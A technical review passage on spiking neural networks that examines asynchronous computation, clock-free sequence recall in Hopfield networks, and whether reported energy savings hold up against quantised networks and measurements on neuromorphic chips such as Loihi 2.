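Koopman, Yousefzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Layer Synchronization in Spiking Neural Networks*, measured what happens when a network's layers stop waiting for one another. They used three datasets: spoken digits, handwritten digits, and hand and arm gestures. The last two were recorded by cameras that report only changes in brightness. Each network had three hidden layers of 64 or 128 spiking neurons.

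In the asynchronous runs, a simulator put new spikes in a queue and processed them eight at a time, drawing from anywhere in the network. It chose them either at random or by the neuron's voltage when it fired, highest first. The team also adapted backpropagation to follow this process, so that a network could train under the conditions in which it would later run.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of spikes per neuron for each example in brackets.

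| Training | Running | Digits | Spoken digits | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised | Synchronised | 94.9 (4.0) | 78.3 (14.4) | 73.9 (46.5) |
| Synchronised | Asynchronous, random order | 62.5 (3.7) | 75.0 (13.9) | 70.1 (44.1) |
| Asynchronous, random order | Same as training | 95.6 (1.5) | 79.6 (5.1) | 77.7 (25.1) |
| Asynchronous, highest voltage first | Same as training | 96.3 (1.5) | 81.6 (6.2) | 85.6 (26.7) |

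Networks trained with synchronisation did worse without it, especially on the digits. Training for asynchrony more than made up for the loss. Koopman and colleagues report up to 50% fewer spikes, decisions up to twice as fast, and accuracy up to about 10% higher, but some differences in the table are larger, such as the 63% drop in spikes on the digits.

These gains are measured against the same small network, trained and run with synchronisation. Koopman and colleagues chose narrow, deep networks to make the effect of waiting easy to see, and did not try to compete with the best systems. Their network reached 81.6% on the spoken digits, while other spiking networks had reached about 95% by 2025.

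Much of the saving came from ending asynchronous runs shortly after the first output neuron fired, while many spikes were still queued. When the simulator let all activity finish, networks trained with synchronisation produced more spikes in asynchronous runs than in synchronised ones. Stopping early did not harm accuracy in networks trained for it, apparently because the spikes that matter most reach the output first. A stricter comparison would include synchronised networks that had also learned to answer before processing all their input.

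The speed result is less certain, because the team measured time as the number of spikes processed before a decision. That is fair for a machine that handles spikes one after another, but a GPU can process a whole layer at once. The networks also still relied partly on a clock, because their input arrived in frames of 10 or 20 milliseconds, and each frame had to finish before the next began.

Training for asynchrony takes far more time and memory. On the spoken digits, one pass through the data took 292 seconds instead of 38 and used about 23 times as much memory. Processing four spikes at a time instead of eight roughly doubled both. This makes the method hard to try on large networks.

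### Recalling a sequence without a clock

Some computations also have to happen in the right order. Gökmen, Fruchart and colleagues (2026), in *Inertial Asynchronous Computation*, studied this in a Hopfield network, a classic model of memory whose units are each either +1 or −1. The network stores each memory as a pattern of these values, using the connections

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ(μ) ξⱼ(μ)

where N is the number of units, ξᵢ(μ) is the value of unit i in pattern μ, and the sum runs over all patterns. Each unit adds up its inputs and takes the sign of the total. If the network starts from a damaged version of a pattern, it restores the original, whether the units update together or one at a time.

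To recall a sequence, such as the frames of a film, the connections have to lead from each pattern to the next:

Kᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢ(μ+1) ξⱼ(μ)

If all the units update together, the network moves cleanly from pattern 1 to pattern 2 and then to pattern 3. If they update one at a time, recall breaks down. Suppose half the units have moved on to pattern 2 while the others still show pattern 1. The input to the next unit is then roughly

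½ ξᵢ(2) + ½ ξᵢ(3)

because the units in pattern 1 push it towards pattern 2, and those already in pattern 2 push it towards pattern 3. In random patterns, the two values disagree at half of the units, and there the inputs cancel. Small disturbances then decide the outcome, and the network ends up in a meaningless mixture.

Gökmen and colleagues solved this by adding a second population of units, p, to the original population, x:

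xᵢ ← sign(Σ Jᵢⱼ xⱼ + λpᵢ)

pᵢ ← sign(Σ Kᵢⱼ xⱼ)

The connections J hold x in its current pattern, while p represents the next pattern and pushes x towards it with strength λ. Consider a unit that is −1 in the current pattern and +1 in the next. Its total input is −1 + λ, so it stays at −1 if λ is 0.5 and switches to +1 if λ is 3. While x is changing, p still mostly represents the same target, so units that switch late get the same push as those that switch early. The researchers compare this to inertia, which carries a rolling ball over bumps that would otherwise stop it.

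With a large λ, the network can recall sequences of up to about 0.17 patterns per neuron in one population. With two populations of 1,000 neurons each, that is about 170 patterns.

The team then built the network on DYNAP-SE, a neuromorphic chip whose analogue circuits imitate neurons in continuous time. Each population had 256 spiking neurons, and the sequence consisted of images of the digits 1 to 4. After a brief starting pulse, the chip cycled through the digits by itself, showing each for about 200 milliseconds. Recall failed beyond roughly the same capacity as in the mathematical model.

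The success on the chip was partly a surprise, because every unit in the model updates exactly once in each round, while the chip's neurons fire irregularly. Completely random firing should have ruined the recall, but the neurons' *refractory period*, a pause after each spike during which they can't fire again, stopped any neuron from getting far ahead. When the team made this pause shorter relative to the response time of the synapses, the chip lost the sequence. The refractory period is therefore useful in a machine without a clock, although an engineer might dismiss it as a by-product of how ion channels in animals recover after a spike.

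A modified version of the network could also clean up noisy films. The researchers trained it on far more noisy copies of each frame than it could memorise, and it replayed clean frames it had never seen.

These results show that a network can keep its place in a sequence without a clock. They give no reason to remove a clock that works, since a synchronised Hopfield network recalls sequences without the extra neurons. The inertia solves a problem caused by asynchrony, so it would be valuable to an engineer who wants asynchronous hardware for another reason, usually to save energy.

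### Counting only the arithmetic

A brain uses about 20 joules a second. If each of its 100 trillion synapses receives three spikes a second, the energy for each spike received is

20 / (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

or about 0.07 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), even if we include everything else the brain does. The true figure depends on the average firing rate, which is uncertain. At 0.3 spikes a second, for example, it would be 0.7 picojoules.

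Papers on spiking networks usually argue that machines can get similar savings because spikes make arithmetic cheaper. An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result, which takes about 4.6 picojoules on the older kind of chip that these papers use as a reference. A spiking unit only has to add the weight when a spike arrives, which takes 0.9. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, and the spiking version runs for four time steps with a 10% chance of a spike on each input at each step:

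ordinary: 1,000 × 4.6 = 4,600 picojoules

spiking: 1,000 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 360 picojoules

By this count, the spiking unit uses about a thirteenth of the energy. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 papers on large spiking networks from 2023 to 2026. Thirteen estimated energy this way, and none measured it on neuromorphic hardware.

### Spikes against small numbers

The ordinary unit in that calculation is a weak baseline. Engineers who want to save energy use *quantised* networks, which round their numbers to a few bits. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, matched each spiking network with a quantised twin that could express the same range of values. A neuron that runs for T time steps can send anything from 0 to T spikes, so its twin needs

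b = ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ bits

where the brackets mean rounding up. With five time steps there are six possible values, which fit into three bits. The spiking neuron has five chances to send a spike, while its twin sends one three-bit number.

The comparison also has to include moving the data. Yan and colleagues assumed that sending one bit as a separate event takes 3 picojoules, because each event needs its own address and routing. A bit in a steady stream takes only 0.25. With five time steps and a 5.7% chance of a spike at each, the average energy for moving one input is

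spiking: 5 × 0.057 × 3 ≈ 0.86 picojoules

quantised: 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 picojoules

Spikes also save some weight reads and multiplications, and once these savings are counted, the two networks use about the same energy. A spiking network with five time steps therefore uses less energy only if its spike rate is below about 5.7%. Raising or lowering the energy needed to move data by half shifts this threshold to between 3.4% and 10.8%.

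Neurons in the cortex would usually meet the condition, since a neuron that fires three times a second is active in only 3% of 10-millisecond steps. Many trained networks don't meet it. With five time steps, the image network VGG16 had spike rates of 7.1% and 9.5% on two standard datasets, and Yan and colleagues calculated that it would use 1.4 and 1.6 times as much energy as its twin. Language models did worse. With 15 time steps, a spiking version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed 3.8 times as much energy as its twin, close to the ratio of 15 time steps to four bits.

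Spiking networks can still use less energy under other conditions. If sending a bit as an event took no more energy than sending it in a stream, the spiking version of VGG16 would use less energy in all 12 cases the team examined. Spiking also used less energy in seven of the 12 cases when each active neuron sent a single spike whose timing carried the value. Both findings depend on details of the chip or how spikes encode values, so the claim that spikes save energy in general is too strong.

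### The energy of remembering

Spiking neurons also need memory. In *STEP*, a set of standard tests for spiking transformers, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) calculated how much energy three versions of a transformer with about 30 million parameters would use. The figures are in millijoules (thousandths of a joule).

| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
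| Quantised | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking version uses the least energy for arithmetic, but a computer has to store every neuron's voltage precisely and update it at each time step. Because of this extra memory use, the spiking version uses slightly more energy in total than the quantised version.

Oh and Lee estimated the energy that three published spiking transformers would need to classify one image on Loihi 2 chips, counting more of what a chip does than the published figures had. Their estimates were 30 to 78 times the published figures, and at least 10 to 26 times under the most favourable assumptions. For one network, the published figure was 4.5 millijoules. It rose to 8.5 when they counted events as a chip would, and to 185 when they included the energy of reading a weight for each event. Adding communication, neuron updates and the power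 that chips draw while switched on brought the total to 353.

None of the three papers claimed to predict the energy use of a real chip. Oh and Lee's figures are also estimates from a simulator, and for one published audio task the simulator predicted less than a tenth of the measured power. Oh and Lee did not estimate how much energy conventional networks would use, so their results don't show which kind of network uses less.

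The energy needed to fetch weights from memory helps to explain the brain's advantage in efficiency. Each event in this simulation takes about 23 picojoules, mostly to fetch a weight, which is more than 300 times the rough figure for a spike in the brain. A modern chip can do the addition itself for about 0.05 picojoules, close to the brain's figure. A synapse holds its own weight and doesn't need to fetch it, so storing weights where the computation happens may be a more valuable feature to copy than the spike.

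### Measurements on real chips

*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (Kasenbacher, Ruepp and Ecke, 2026) compared a single Loihi 2 chip with a workstation GPU on the task of describing an image with small visual features, using as few as possible. Units that represent similar features inhibit one another, and most end up inactive. Both machines ran this process for 1,000 rounds.

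The table shows four of the settings. A higher sparsity setting leaves fewer units active.

| Images and filters | Sparsity setting | Time, Loihi 2 / GPU (ms) | Energy, Loihi 2 / GPU (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 pixels, 5 × 5 filters | 0.15 | 5,550 / 101 | 3.46 / 15.1 |
| 100 × 100 pixels, 3 × 3 filters | 0.15 | 1,377 / 105 | 1.07 / 10.5 |
| 100 × 100 pixels, 3 × 3 filters | 1.5 | 848 / 104 | 0.50 / 10.7 |
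| Full size, 3 × 3 filters | 1.5 | 191 / 103 | 0.30 / 26.5 |

Loihi 2 used 4 to 88 times less energy than the GPU but took 2 to 55 times as long. Making the activity sparser halved Loihi 2's energy use in the second and third rows and barely changed the GPU's. This is good evidence for event-driven computation on a chip that can skip inactive units.

But the energy figures exclude the power each machine draws when idle, which made up 58% to 88% of Loihi 2's total in earlier measurements cited by Oh and Lee. The GPU took about 100 milliseconds whatever the size of the image, which suggests it had spare capacity. It would probably use less energy per image if it processed many at once. Kasenbacher and colleagues warn that the GPU belongs to a different class of hardware. Image quality was also often lower on Loihi 2.

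The energy used to move data on and off a chip can matter too. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that a GPU used the most energy to run the simulation itself, but that loading the network onto a SpiNNaker2 chip and reading out the results took 10 to 100 times as much energy as on the conventional machines. This overhead could cancel the whole energy saving on a short job, but it would hardly matter for an always-on sensor that loaded its network once and ran it for months.

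The Loihi 2 experiment also shows why the features need separate tests. The saving didn't depend on all-or-nothing spikes, because the events carried numbers, or on neurons updating without a clock, because the chip moved through the 1,000 rounds in step.

### Where asynchrony is useful

Evolution could hardly have given the brain a precise common clock. Thin axons carry signals at about one metre a second, so a clock signal would take 100 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres, while a neuron can respond to its inputs in a few milliseconds. Rhythms of electrical activity loosely coordinate groups of neurons, but they don't make every neuron update at once. A signal can cross a chip in about a nanosecond. The brain's lack of a clock is therefore only weak evidence that asynchrony is a good way to compute.

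On a single GPU, asynchrony looks like an accident of biology, because the hardware is built to process whole layers together and training for asynchrony slows learning. The accuracy gains Koopman reports are the best evidence that asynchrony might help on any hardware, but they come from small simulated networks with weak baselines.

Machines with hundreds of chips have the same problem as the brain, because messages take time to travel and everything waits for the slowest part. Asynchrony is therefore useful in these machines too, and it also suits a sensor that has to react to rare events as soon as they happen. On present evidence, though, it is useful only on suitable hardware.

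A fair test would compare a network trained for asynchrony, running on a chip with no synchronisation such as Speck, with a quantised network on an efficient conventional chip. Both networks should be able to produce an answer early, and energy measurements should include idle power and loading. As a compromise, *AIGOR* proposes letting each core keep its own clock and wait only for its neighbours, which would avoid most of the overhead of a global barrier while keeping spikes in order from one step to the next.
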